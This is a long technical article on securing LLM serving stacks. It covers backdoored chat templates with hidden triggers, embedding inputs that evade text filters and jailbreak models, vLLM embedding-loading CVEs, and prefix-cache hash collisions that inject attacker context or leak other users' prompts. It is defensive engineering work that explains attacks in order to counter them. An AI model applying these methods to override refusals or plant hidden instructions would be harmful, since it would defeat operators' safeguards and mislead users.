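
### Altered templates in downloaded models

An open-weight model's download usually includes its chat template. The template runs on every request, after the application has assembled the messages and before the model reads them. A log of the messages therefore omits any text the template adds.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (2026), Fogel, Hofman and colleagues tested how much harm this could do. They changed only the template, not the weights, so that it inserted a hidden instruction when a trigger appeared in the conversation. Across 18 models from seven families, average factual accuracy fell from 90 to 15 per cent when the trigger was present. In a second test, the models gave out web addresses chosen by the attacker more than 80 per cent of the time. Without the trigger, performance did not measurably change.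 The attack worked on four serving engines, and automated scans on the largest site for sharing open models did not flag it.

The attacker doesn't need access to the operator's servers, but must get the operator to install the altered package. The obvious way to do this is through repackaged models, such as compressed copies from third parties. Testing the model's behaviour is a weak defence, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger will see normal answers.

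Comparing files works better. An operator can take the template from the original publisher, have someone read it, record its hash and refuse to start the server if the hash changes. A template is far shorter than a model's billions of weights, and a reviewer can look for conditions that depend on what the user wrote. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one somebody approved, so it doesn't help if the original publisher was malicious and nobody read the template. vLLM lets operators specify their own template at startup and, by default, doesn't trust one that arrives inside a request. Both settings are worth checking in any deployment.

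### Choosing between the controls

Companies usually start by requiring approval for prompt changes. xAI already had this requirement in May 2025, but it failed because the live prompt could be changed without approval. Approval protects a prompt only if permissions on the production system block unapproved text. The person who edits a prompt should not be able to approve it, deploy it alone or alter the logs afterwards. A small company may not have enough staff to separate all of these roles. In that case, the most useful separation is probably to prevent the editor from altering the logs, since that at least preserves the evidence.

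The server can enforce the approval automatically by hashing the unseen text before each request and comparing the result with a list of approved versions. This check can't show whether an approved instruction was a good idea. It should cover the fully assembled text, not just the prompt file. If the extra instructions in the July 2025 incident came from other code, a hash of the prompt file might have passed throughout, but a hash of the assembled text would have changed. Names, dates and retrieved passages differ between requests, so the server has to hash the fixed parts and log the variable ones with their sources.

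Server-held history defends against a different attacker, the client. If the server stores the conversation and accepts only the new message, the client cannot rewrite earlier turns. The operator must still check that the user owns the conversation whose identifier they send, and must protect a store of private messages that might otherwise not exist. OpenAI keeps stored responses for 30 days by default, which some customers cannot accept. Signed history avoids most of that storage but has the rollback problem. A forged history may do little harm to others if the chatbot only answers its own user, but it matters more when the model can spend money or act on other people's data. Neither method protects reasoning kept as cached state.

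Published prompts let people outside the company notice a bad instruction that insiders approved. The forecasting group AI Futures Project made the case for them in *Make The Prompt Public*, after the Grok incident. Few companies have published theirs. The Future of Life Institute found that seven of the nine developers it assessed, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had no transparency about their deployed system prompts. Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, but the published versions omit descriptions of the model's tools, and changes to these prompts don't apply to its API.

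Regulators may see more than the public does. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to include the system prompt in a report on each model, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* warns that reviewing the prompt may certify the developer's intentions rather than the model's behaviour, since the model may not follow its instructions and training can change how it behaves without changing the prompt. To rely on a submitted prompt, a regulator would also need to test the running system and confirm that the servers send the same prompt the company submitted.

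## Deciding who may submit embeddings instead of text

Approval rules, hashes and logs protect a prompt because it is text, which a person or a filter can read. Some serving engines also let the caller send embeddings directly. The operator then receives an array of numbers instead of text, and text filters cannot check it.

### How embeddings skip the text checks

With prompt embeddings, the caller splits the text into tokens, looks up each one in the model's embedding table and sends the resulting numbers. The server never runs its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* page notes that the model can also process embeddings that match no token in its vocabulary, so the caller can send numbers that aren't in the table.

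vLLM accepts prompt embeddings through two interfaces. In the older Completions interface, the server adds no chat template, so the caller's embeddings must already include the system prompt and the markers that separate speakers. Someone who sends plain text to this interface also writes the whole prompt, but the operator can read that prompt afterwards. In the chat interface, the server applies the template and inserts the embeddings where the caller put them. They can go in any message, including the system message, with ordinary text on either side.

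According to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* page for Dynamo, its software for running models across many machines, a request may contain both a text prompt and embeddings, and the server then ignores the text. A text filter in front of the server would approve a harmless sentence that the model never reads, and raise no error. The usage report would also look normal, because Dynamo takes the token count from the number of embeddings.

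Callers can also submit images as embeddings. A multimodal model uses a separate component, the vision encoder, to turn a picture into embeddings, and vLLM's *Multimodal Inputs* page explains how a caller can run the encoder elsewhere and send only its output. Image embeddings have their own setting, so turning off prompt embeddings does not turn them off.

### Why operators enable the feature

NVIDIA lists several uses for prompt embeddings, including storing the embeddings of frequent prompts, using specialised embedding models, and protecting privacy. It calls prompt embeddings a "secure alternative input method" because the sensitive text never reaches the server. But vLLM's developers tell operators to enable the feature only for trusted users.

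Sending embeddings instead of text adds little privacy if the client looks up each token in the model's own embedding table. The server has the same table, so its operator can match each embedding to its row and recover the text.

Most retrieval systems do not need to submit embeddings to the language model, because they use embeddings only to search a document collection and then give the model the text of the passages they find. But AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* names retrieval pipelines and multimodal encoders as systems whose embeddings an operator might feed directly into the model. In that design, anyone who can edit the stored vectors can change the model's input, and a reviewer who opens the database sees only numbers. Storing the source text with each vector helps, because the operator can encode the text again and compare the result with the stored vector.

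### Flaws in loading the numbers

vLLM's record shows that accepting embeddings is risky even before the model processes them. Since November 2025 its developers have had to fix a series of flaws in this code, listed here under their CVE numbers, the identifiers in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

| Flaw | Published | What a request could do | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
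| CVE-2025-62164 | November 2025 | Corrupt memory, crash the server, possibly run code | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1 |
| CVE-2025-62372 | November 2025 | Crash the engine with image embeddings of the wrong shape | 0.5.5 to before 0.11.1 |
| CVE-2026-56340 | January 2026, CVE number in June | Exploit the first flaw wherever the feature was on | 0.10.2 to before 0.13.0 |
| CVE-2026-55514 | July 2026 | Crash the server, with some models, by sending only embeddings | 0.12.0 to before 0.24.0 |
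| CVE-2026-73557 | August 2026 | Get past the check that fixed the first flaw | 0.20.2rc0 to before 0.26.0 |

The first flaw came from the file format. vLLM receives embeddings as a tensor (an array of numbers) in the format of PyTorch, the library it runs on. A sparse tensor saves space by listing only the nonzero entries and their positions. The server rebuilds the full array by writing each entry to its listed position. If a position lies outside the array, the server overwrites other memory. PyTorch can check the positions first, but this check is off by default to save time. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, a malicious tensor could crash vLLM and might let an attacker run code on the server.

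Version 0.11.1 protected most users by refusing embeddings unless the operator had enabled them. OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), an advisory dated 8 January, called this fix insufficient because servers with the feature enabled still did not check the positions. Version 0.13.0 added the missing check. The flaw involving wrongly shaped image embeddings affected servers running any multimodal model, even one not meant to accept image embeddings (GitLab's *CVE-2025-62372*, 2025). *GHSA-wv77-2vpf-vmmg*, another advisory from January, reports that the first fix for this flaw also only added a setting to enable embeddings.

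According to the advisories, the November patch introduced the switch, but the switch seems to be older. DarkLight1337 (2025), a vLLM developer, disabled prompt embeddings by default in May 2025 because supporting them slowed the engine's start-up. Miggo's *CVE-2025-62372*, an entry in a security company's database, may explain the discrepancy. It says the patch made the loading functions check the switches before handling any embeddings. If so, the affected versions could load a dangerous tensor even with the feature turned off. A simple test might have missed this, because a server can reject a request after loading the tensor. Removing the embedding fields at a proxy, before requests reach vLLM, avoids the problem.

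The January advisory had no CVE number until June, so a scanner that searched only for CVE numbers would have missed it for five months. The advisory's severity score of 8.8 out of 10 included possible theft and alteration of data. NIST, the US standards agency, counted only loss of service in its rating, although the flaw's description in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) still mentions memory corruption. The NVD entry also lists Red Hat's AI Inference Server as affected, so an operator can have the flaw without having installed vLLM separately.

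The August flaw was a timing error in the new check. PyTorch has a single on/off setting for the check across the whole server process, so when the server loaded several embeddings at once, one task could finish and turn the check off while another still depended on it. NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026) rates the flaw as medium, with only a small loss of service, though an invalid tensor could again reach the operation that had caused the original memory corruption. Version 0.26.0 fixed it. According to vLLM's developer documentation, the current code uses a lock to keep the tasks from interfering with one another. By default, the server also rejects tensors that would take up more than 2 gibibytes, because a valid sparse tensor of a few kilobytes can expand to several gigabytes.

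The July flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026), let a Completions request containing only embeddings shut down the whole server if the model used M-RoPE, a method of encoding positions. The request did not need to contain a malformed tensor. An operator who enables embeddings should therefore run at least version 0.26.0 and expect further fixes.

### What a valid tensor can still do

These fixes make embeddings safe to load but don't restrict what they make the model do. An embedding chosen to override a refusal can have the right shape, valid positions and a modest size, and so pass every check. Fort's experiments showed that a single position can determine dozens or hundreds of output tokens, so size limits help little.

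The danger of accepting embeddings depends on who receives the answer. If callers use a private model only for themselves, the main risk is that they get around its refusals. If the application places their embeddings next to its own instructions and then lets the model read other people's records or use tools, the embeddings may override those instructions and harm others.

*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that used white-box access to open models of about 7 billion parameters to choose embeddings that almost completely bypassed safety training.

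Later work suggests that an attacker doesn't need the weights. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) found that write access to the embeddings alone, with repeated attempts, was enough to make six small open models answer all 100 harmful requests in a public benchmark. The unaltered models already answered 48 per cent of the requests on average when given 20 tries at each, and two answered nearly all, but Llama-3.1-8B, the most resistant, went from 8 to 100 per cent. Keeping a model's weights secret is therefore not a good reason to let the public submit embeddings.

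### Training the model to resist

A defence inside the model would be convenient because it would work whichever interface the attacker used. The best-known candidate is circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts the internal activations associated with harmful answers. It looked strong in its original evaluation, but *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a later test in which Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to that evaluation's embedding attack and succeeded every time against both released models.

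Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, instead trained the model to represent a malicious instruction internally as if it were a similar harmless one. In the stronger version, AdLIRA, they alternated this with training the early layers to produce representations that still bypass the defence. They then attacked the trained models with embeddings. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

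| Model | As released | Circuit breakers | AdLIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.3 | 93.7 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8 | 65.6 | 28.1 |

AdLIRA did this with almost no loss on a general knowledge test and no refusals of harmless requests. On Gemma, it also stopped more attacks when the attacker controlled every number in an embedding than older methods did when the attacker controlled only one in 32. Even so, between a quarter and a half of the attacks worked. The researchers also limited how finely the attack could search, which affects its strength. A real attacker need not observe that limit and might do better.

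Many defences that use embeddings in training are designed to resist malicious text, not malicious embeddings. In continuous adversarial training, for example, developers alter a model's embeddings during training for this purpose. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains mathematically why this can work, using a simplified transformer that solves regression problems. It offers no guarantee for a full-sized model whose callers can set the embeddings themselves.

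Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, accept that some attacks will succeed and train the model to respond to them with vague or unworkable answers instead of usable instructions. They treat text attacks as the realistic threat and embedding attacks as a worst-case stress test, and they say that defences against adaptive attackers are underexplored, particularly in embedding space. This division is reasonable for a service that accepts only text, but embedding attacks become a realistic threat when an operator lets users submit embeddings.

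### Converting submitted vectors back to tokens

A server could also try to turn the embeddings back into text. *Embedding Poisoning* (2025) proposes this as a direction for research, without testing it. For each submitted vector *e*, the server would find the token whose embedding points in the most similar direction:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t} \frac{e \cdot E_t}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert E_t \rVert}$$

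Here *E*<sub>t</sub> is the table row for token *t*, and the fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The server could then run its usual filter on the recovered text.

If a server checks embeddings by converting them to their nearest tokens and filtering the resulting text, its protection depends on what it then sends to the model. If it sends the original vectors, an attacker can make changes too small to alter the nearest tokens, so the model processes input that the filter never checked. Sending the recovered tokens prevents this, but it also breaks legitimate uses that rely on image embeddings or other vectors with no counterpart in the vocabulary. For the remaining uses, clients could simply send text.

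In the paper's own attack, the attacker uploads a modified model package containing code that alters the embeddings as the model runs, so the victim's server does not need an embedding interface. Comparing the package's file hashes with the original publisher's, as with chat templates, would reveal the modification.

### Three ways to restrict access

No published defence makes embeddings from strangers safe, so the decision comes down to who may send them.

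| Choice | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Disable both kinds of embedding input | Direct choice of embeddings, and the loading flaws if the server rejects the data before loading it | Malicious text, and malicious images if the model accepts them |
| Accept embeddings only from trusted callers | Direct submission by outsiders | A compromised or careless trusted caller |
| Accept raw text and images and encode them on the server | Direct choice of embeddings, while keeping image features | Indirect control through pixels |

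Disabling embedding input suits most deployments. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of system prompt extraction, notes that the OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI interfaces it tested required text prompts and gave no access to embeddings. To do this in vLLM, the operator has to leave two settings off, one for prompt embeddings and one for embeddings of images, audio and video. According to its *vLLM Multimodal* page, NVIDIA's Dynamo blocks all media, including ordinary images, until the operator turns on a setting.

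Limiting the feature to trusted callers takes more than an API key. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) suggests a key as one protection against the image-embedding crash, but the key protects only some of the server's addresses. According to vLLM's security guide, at least one address gives access to the same text-generation functions without a key, and the optional gRPC interface has no authentication at all. The guide recommends a reverse proxy, a separate server that passes on only the kinds of request the operator has allowed. Since the embedding switches apply to a whole vLLM server, an operator with both trusted and untrusted callers needs either two servers or a proxy that removes embeddings from untrusted callers' requests.

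The trusted caller should normally be the operator's own software, not a customer with a paid account. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* guide for NIM, its packaged model servers, describes a suitable arrangement in which a proxy receives text from users, turns it into embeddings and forwards them to the model. The operator can filter and log the text at the proxy. This works only if users cannot reach the model server directly and the proxy never forwards user-supplied vectors, which the server would receive from a trusted address.

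Encoding everything on the server is the best choice for a public service that needs images. The server must then run the vision encoder and handle image files safely. If callers may send a web address instead of a file, attackers could make the server fetch from internal systems, so vLLM's guide recommends limiting fetches to a list of permitted domains. The engine's cache matching must also prevent one image's cached state from being reused for another.

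### Images as a continuous input

An image is less restricted than text, even when the server encodes it. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, each with 256 possible values, or about 6.3 million bits. A 1,000-token prompt contains about 17,000 bits, at roughly 17 bits per token. Pixel values are whole numbers, but the steps between them are so small that an attacker can adjust an image almost as freely as a list of embeddings.

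The encoder reduces this freedom because it compresses the picture, and some embeddings may not correspond to any possible image. An attacker who sends pixels therefore has less control than one who sends embeddings. With white-box access, however, the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the answer and adjust the picture step by step. The result may look ordinary to a reviewer. Software that extracts text from images can catch instructions printed in a picture, but it won't catch tiny pixel changes that contain no words.

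With a closed model, the attacker cannot make that calculation directly. They have to design the image on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one, or adjust it through repeated requests. The embedding studies don't show how often such images succeed against a commercial service, because Schwinn, Dubey, Easley and their colleagues all tested open models and set the embeddings directly. An operator of an open-weight multimodal model can't rely on this obstacle, because the attacker can download the same encoder and language model and prepare the image in private.

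If a deployment doesn't need images, the operator can set vLLM's per-request limits on images, audio and video to zero. If it does need them, the operator can restrict what the model may do after reading an image, for instance by requiring a person to approve any payment or message to a third party.

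## Matching each request to cache computed from the same text

An operator who accepts only text and ordinary image files still depends on the serving engine to find the right cached state for each request. Most engines do this by comparing short lookup keys instead of the full texts. If two different inputs share a key, the model uses state computed from someone else's text. *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker could cause this deliberately for about five cents.

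### From a prefix to a lookup key

In vLLM, the lookup key is the hash of a block, and it has nothing to do with the keys in attention. For block *i* it is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, b_i,\, e_i)$$

Here *H* is the hash function, *h*<sub>i−1</sub> is the lookup key of the previous block, and *b*<sub>i</sub> is the list of tokens in this block. The last part, *e*<sub>i</sub>, covers anything else that affects the state. For example, it includes the hash of any image, because the prompt contains the same placeholder tokens whatever the image shows. The first block has no predecessor, so the engine supplies a starting value.

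Because each lookup key includes the one before it, two prompts that differ in their first word get different lookup keys throughout, even if the next thousand words are identical.

The chain also spreads errors. If a user's first block matches an entry that was computed from different text, the engine computes the second block from the wrong state and stores the result under the lookup key for the right text, where later requests can find it. An operator who discovers a collision should therefore clear the whole cache, not just one block.

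An engine can avoid the problem by comparing the tokens. SGLang stores prefixes in a tree and follows the branch whose token numbers match the request, according to *SGLang RadixCache & Memory Management*, an outside developer's reading of the code. Many engines use hashes instead, partly because they are more convenient when several machines share a cache.

### Accidental and deliberate collisions

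An ideal hash function gives each input an effectively random value of *b* bits. If a cache holds *n* blocks, the chance that any two of them share a lookup key is about

$$P \approx 1 - e^{-n^2/2^{\,b+1}}$$

With a billion blocks and a 64-bit hash, *n*² is 10¹⁸ and 2⁶⁵ is about 3.7 × 10¹⁹, so the exponent is about −0.027 and the chance of a collision is about 2.7 per cent. With a 256-bit hash, the chance is about 4 in 10⁶⁰. The risk grows quickly with the number of blocks, and ten billion would make a 64-bit collision about 93 per cent likely. But a billion blocks of 16 tokens is far more than one server can hold. With 100,000 blocks, the chance of a 64-bit collision is about 3 in 10 billion, so few operators need to worry about accidental collisions.

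These odds do not apply to an attacker who chooses the inputs. Matching one particular value of an ideal 64-bit hash would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ guesses, or nearly 6,000 years at 100 million guesses a second. But many engines use fast hash functions designed to spread ordinary data evenly, and their arithmetic is simple enough for an attacker to skip most of the guessing. A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, is designed to prevent such shortcuts.

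### The flaw in vLLM

Early versions of vLLM computed lookup keys with Python's built-in hash function, which gives the same result for the same token numbers on every machine. The chain of hashes started from the hash of Python's "None" object. Up to Python 3.11, this starting value came from a memory address that usually changed each time the program started, so an attacker could not predict the keys. Python 3.12 replaced it with a constant, which removed a protection that vLLM's developers had apparently never planned.

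NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, published on 7 February 2025, explains that, as a result, someone who knew a prompt in use could fill the cache with a different prompt that had the same lookup key, and the engine would then reuse the wrong state. Version 0.7.2 fixed the flaw by making the starting value unpredictable again. The weak hash function remained the default until version 0.11 replaced it with SHA-256. vLLM had added SHA-256 as an option in version 0.8.3 and advised operators with several tenants to use it.

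A stronger hash is slower, but the extra time is small. In *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a discussion on vLLM's forum, a contributor hashed 50,000 tokens on a laptop in 0.83 milliseconds with the built-in function and 3.64 with SHA-256. vLLM's *Prefix caching* page puts the extra time at about 6 milliseconds for the same number of tokens.

### What deliberate collisions achieved

Wu and colleagues examined seven engines that cache text prefixes and judged five of them open to deliberate collisions.

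| Engine | How it matched text | Open to text collisions? | Response by the time of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Python's built-in hash | Yes | Fixed |
| AIBrix | xxHash | Yes | Fixed |
| LMDeploy | Python's built-in hash | Yes | Confirmed |
| rtp-llm | Jenkins hash | Yes | Confirmed |
| TGI | xxHash | Yes | Not among the projects notified |
| TensorRT-LLM | A hash similar to FNV | No | – |
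| SGLang | Comparison of tokens | No | Confirmed a separate problem with images |

They carried out the text attacks only on vLLM 0.6.4. For the other four engines, the evidence is an analysis of their design, which the developers confirmed in three cases. VulDB's *Vllm aibrix 0.2.0 prefix cache reuse* gives the same kind of cause for AIBrix, which is software for running models on clusters of machines, as for vLLM. AIBrix's hash function always started from a fixed value, so outsiders could predict its results.

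In the main experiment, a local server ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with a system prompt modelled on Grok's published one. The attacker could send requests like any other user but had no access to the server's memory. Finding a malicious prompt with a matching lookup key took about 30 minutes on two processor cores. The engine reused the malicious state in every trial, and that state altered the model's later answers.

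In another test, the model reviewed program code and warned about a malicious package. It gave no warning when the attacker had first submitted a harmless program with the same lookup key. In a variation, the model overlooked part of a program that had the same lookup key as an earlier part. Here people and text filters could see the dangerous code, but the model did not read it. This reverses the usual form of hidden context, in which the model reads something people cannot see.

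The attacker must know the target prefix token for token and store the colliding state before the engine stores the genuine one. On a busy service, the genuine system prompt is nearly always in the cache already, although the researchers found occasions when an attacker could store the colliding state first. They also assumed that the attacker could send unlimited requests, which a commercial service would probably not allow.

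Publishing a system prompt gives this attacker the exact text to match. Replacing a weak hash function is a better defense than keeping the prompt secret, because users can often extract the prompt anyway.

### Why the official rating is low

OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) still rated the vLLM flaw 2.6 out of 10, or "low", in a version dated 28 October 2026, eight months after Wu and colleagues presented their results. Their paper does not give CVE numbers for its findings, but the vLLM flaw it describes has the same cause and the same first fix.

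The score comes from CVSS, a standard formula for rating software flaws. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-25183* rates the attack as complex and dependent on another user's action, with a low impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. The complexity rating is defensible because the attacker needs the exact prompt and the right moment. The required action is only the victim's normal use of the service.

A "low" rating for integrity impact is harder to justify when the attacker can replace the instructions for everyone who shares the cache. Changing this rating to "high" raises the score to 4.8. The score becomes 5.3 if normal use doesn't count as user interaction, and 6.5 if a 30-minute search also counts as low attack complexity. All three scores are in the "medium" band. The confidentiality rating is questionable too, since the vLLM project now warns that collisions could "leak private information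 in multi-tenant environments".

A company that patches only medium- and high-severity flaws would not have patched this one. That would have been reasonable for a private server with one trusted user. When strangers share a server, the number of people using the cache is a better guide to the danger than the severity score.

### Four rules for a shared cache

Wu and colleagues describe the lookup key of any such cache with one formula:

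$$k = H(S(d, m),\, \mathrm{id})$$

Here *d* is the input and *m* is its metadata, such as the width of an image. *S* serialises both into a string of bytes. The hash function *H* combines these bytes with *id*, which identifies the tenant or group, to produce the lookup key *k*. The formula leads to four design rules.

| Rule | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful serialisation | Inputs that produce the same bytes have the same meaning | Leaving out an image's dimensions |
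| Separate namespaces | Different tenants get different lookup keys | Letting every tenant share one cache |
| Collision-resistant hashing | Different bytes practically never produce the same lookup key | Using Python's built-in hash |
| Safe retrieval | The cache returns an entry only when the match satisfies the other rules | Treating similar questions as identical |

Even a good hash function gives two different inputs the same key if they are serialised to the same bytes. vLLM used BLAKE3, a cryptographic hash, for images, but it hashed only the sequence of pixel values. An image of 2 by 6 pixels and one of 3 by 4 could therefore get the same lookup key if they contained the same 12 values in the same order. In the researchers' test, a model that screened out dog photos for a cat lovers' club correctly recognised a dog. The attacker then submitted, at almost no cost, a distorted image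 with the same values, in which the model detected no dog. After that, the original photo passed too.

vLLM now converts images to a common colour format and includes their dimensions, and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM adopted the same method. *pypi vllm 0.9.0*, a copy of that version's release notes, lists a fix for image hash collisions.

One serialisation failure in the paper seems harmless for a KV cache. Some tokenizers replace every unfamiliar character with the same "unknown" token, so two different texts can produce identical tokens. The model would have received the same tokens without a cache, so the cached state is correct for both texts.

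A more serious exception arises in vLLM, which lets a client attach its own identifier to an image, recording or video. To avoid hashing large files repeatedly, the engine uses this identifier instead of a hash of the content. vLLM's security guide warns that if two callers send the same identifier with different files, the engine uses the first caller's file for both. The second caller gets an answer about the wrong file, and someone who deliberately reuses another customer's identifier can learn about that customer's file. The guide recommends that clients choose random identifiers. An operator with untrusted clients can also remove the field at a proxy, so that vLLM hashes the content as usual.

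Semantic caches break the rule on retrieval by design, because they store finished answers and return one whenever a new question is similar enough to an old one. Wu and colleagues attacked GPTCache, a popular semantic cache, to try to steer customers to a competitor when they wanted to cancel a subscription. On average, 66 per cent of the genuine questions matched a planted entry. Having a second model check each match before the cache returned it lowered this to 27 per cent but added a delay of 0.2 to 3 seconds. GPTCache adopted this check as an option. Since many questions still matched a planted entry, a public service would be safer sharing only answers that staff have approved.

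### When a correct match reveals a prompt

Even a perfect hash function does not stop an attacker from guessing other users' prompts and watching for cache hits. In *I Know What You Asked* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured how much an ordinary user could learn this way. Their attack, PromptPeek, recovers another user's prompt one token at a time. The main target was SGLang, which at the time served waiting requests with the longest cached match first, so an attacker could tell from the order of the replies which guess was right.

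In tests of Llama2-13B on a single graphics processor with simulated users, an attacker who knew a prompt's template recovered all or part of the user's input 99 per cent of the time. An attacker who knew the input recovered the template 98 per cent of the time, and one with no prior knowledge succeeded 95 per cent of the time. With a known template, 60 requests were enough to find out a person's gender, age, weight and height.

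The attack's success depended on how long the victim's state stayed in memory, which in turn depended on the size of the memory and the number of other requests. A large commercial service may behave quite differently. Matching only whole blocks should make guessing harder, because an attacker who gets 15 of 16 tokens right sees no match. This helps less when the template supplies most of the block.

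vLLM has a related leak, CVE-2025-46570, which uses response times instead of the order of replies. Its guide cites research in which timing distinguished matches from misses almost perfectly once eight tokens matched.

### What tenant salts protect and what they cost

Stopping tenants from matching each other's cache entries fixes both leaks, and this is the purpose of vLLM's cache salt. The engine adds the salt sent with a request to the first block's lookup key. Each later key is computed from the one before it, so the salt changes those keys too.

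A secret salt also makes collisions harder to arrange, because the attacker can no longer calculate the victim's lookup keys in advance. Wu, Ying and colleagues estimated the protection from an unpredictable starting value, which works in a similar way. With 50,000 prompts of 400 tokens in the cache, an attacker would have to send about a trillion messages, costing about $88 million, to hit any stored block by luck.

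The salt has to be a long random value, because an attacker who guesses another tenant's salt can share that tenant's cache. vLLM recommends 256 random bits and advises against user names or account numbers. The safest design has the operator's gateway check who the caller is and then add the salt, overwriting any value the caller sent, so that customers cannot forget the salt or use someone else's.

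Salts make the cache less efficient. If 1,000 tenants use the same 2,000-token system prompt, the engine processes those 2,000 tokens once without salts, but up to 2 million tokens with a salt for each tenant. For OPT-13B, the 1,000 cached copies would take about 1.6 terabytes of memory, so the engine would have to discard many of them and recompute them later.

A salt for each organisation requires less recomputation than one for each user, but it lets colleagues test guesses about one another's prompts. That may be acceptable in a small company but not in a hospital. Placing the salt after the common system prompt would let everyone share only the cache for that prompt, but vLLM adds its salt only at the beginning.

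### Current defaults

| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix caching | On | On |
| Text matching | SHA-256 | Comparison of tokens |
| Separation of tenants | Only if requests carry a salt | Only if requests carry an extra key, such as a salt |

Both engines therefore match text safely by default, but neither separates tenants unless an operator configures it to. vLLM's configuration code also still offers xxHash, which is faster but not cryptographic. *v0.29.0*, a copy of vLLM's release notes from September 2026, reports that the starting value of the chain is predictable by default again, so that several machines can share a cache without extra configuration. This does little harm with SHA-256, but an operator who switches to xxHash on such a version loses both the strong hash function and the unpredictable starting value. Although Wu, Ying and colleagues did not test that combination,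 and the current xxHash option produces 128 bits, the small time saving hardly justifies the risk on a shared server.

Images need a separate check on SGLang. The paper found that SGLang hashed them with xxHash or a shortened SHA-256. It listed SGLang among the projects that had confirmed the problem, but not among those that had fixed it.

OpenAI turns prompt caching on by default. Like Anthropic and Microsoft, it promises to keep the caches of different organisations or subscriptions separate. Outsiders cannot check these promises, because Wu, Ying and colleagues did not test closed services and the companies' hash functions are unknown.

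Hosts of open models may offer less isolation. According to W&B's *Prefix caching* page, requests to its hosted models may share cached state with other callers' requests by default, and customers must send a salt to prevent this. The sample salt is a readable label containing a tenant and user number, which customers should replace with a random value.

Operators can safely test whether tenants' caches are separate by sending the same long prompt first as one tenant and then as another. The second response should show zero cached tokens. If the first tenant then repeats the prompt, the count should be above zero. If it isn't, caching may be off or the engine may not be reporting it, and the second tenant's zero is not evidence that the caches are separate.

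## Limiting cache reuse outside the original context

Most engines let a request reuse cached state only if its text matches from the first token, and strong hashes and salts protect this rule. Position-independent reuse relaxes the rule to save more computation, so a passage such as a page of a manual can match regardless of the text before it. Even an accurate match can then give a user cached state that someone else's text has influenced.

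### What exact matching costs

If a retrieval system puts the same documents into a prompt in a new order, exact-prefix reuse ends at the first difference and the engine has to process almost all of them again. *Nebula* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calculated how much of the input each rule could reuse in six public workloads with an unlimited cache.

| Workload | Exact prefix | Any matching passage |
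|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents (doc2dial) | 2.6% | 99.7% |
| Questions about documents (QuAC) | 3.2% | 87.5% |
| Retrieval service (RAGPulse) | 31.5% | 72.0% |
| Several agents writing software together | 77.6% | 96.6% |
| Retail agent with tools | 92.6% | 96.7% |
| Coding agent | 95.3% | 97.5% |

The operator of a single coding agent has little reason to give up exact matching, because each request mostly repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end. Retrieval services could gain much more from giving it up.

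Operators can get some of that gain without changing the rule. *KV-Repurpose* (Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) simulated a service where a few long documents drew most of the requests. With 30 gigabytes of cache, reuse by passage covered 63.9 per cent of the tokens, while exact-prefix reuse covered only 3.3 per cent. Four in five of these requests began with their own timestamp, which broke the match before the document started. An operator with prompts like these should first try moving the timestamp after the document.

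Operators normally have to turn on position-independent reuse. LMCache, which adds cache storage to engines such as vLLM, offers it as a separate mode that the operator selects when starting the server. According to LMCache's *CacheBlend* page, this mode can reuse any repeated passage and recomputes a small part of it. UCM, another cache system, starts every passage's lookup key from the same fixed value, so the key does not depend on the text before the passage, according to UCM's *CacheBlend* page.

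### How a passage keeps traces of earlier text

Attention mixes earlier text into a passage's cached state, as with the word "bank" after a paragraph about rivers. Suppose one word of the passage has a value of 1 in the first layer and gives itself a weight of 0.6. The remaining 0.4 goes to a word in the preceding text. If that word has a value of 2, the attention output is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4

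If it has a value of −2, the output is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2

The next layer computes the passage word's key and value from this result. When the engine later drops the preceding text and keeps only the passage, the effect of the 1.4 or the −0.2 stays in the cache.

Engines correct a passage's keys for its new position, but the text that originally preceded it still influences them, and that influence can be large. *Fast to Start, Slow to Finish* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 10 and 47 per cent of passages' attention in the middle and upper layers went to the passages before them. Zhang and colleagues found that putting different text in front of a passage changed its keys by about 50 per cent on average and its values by about 25 per cent. When they instead added random noise to a cache, a 20 per cent change was enough to alter the output.

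Ikeda and colleagues found that the traces can include personal information. They placed a sentence containing a surname before a document, stored only the document's state, and reused it in a request that did not contain the name. For 35 of 100 surnames, the model produced the right name in at least one of three tries. It never did when the first request left the name out. Their prompts asked the model to state the name, so ordinary conversations would probably leak less often. Still, a reviewer who read the document and the second request would not have found the name in either.

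### Changing another user's answer

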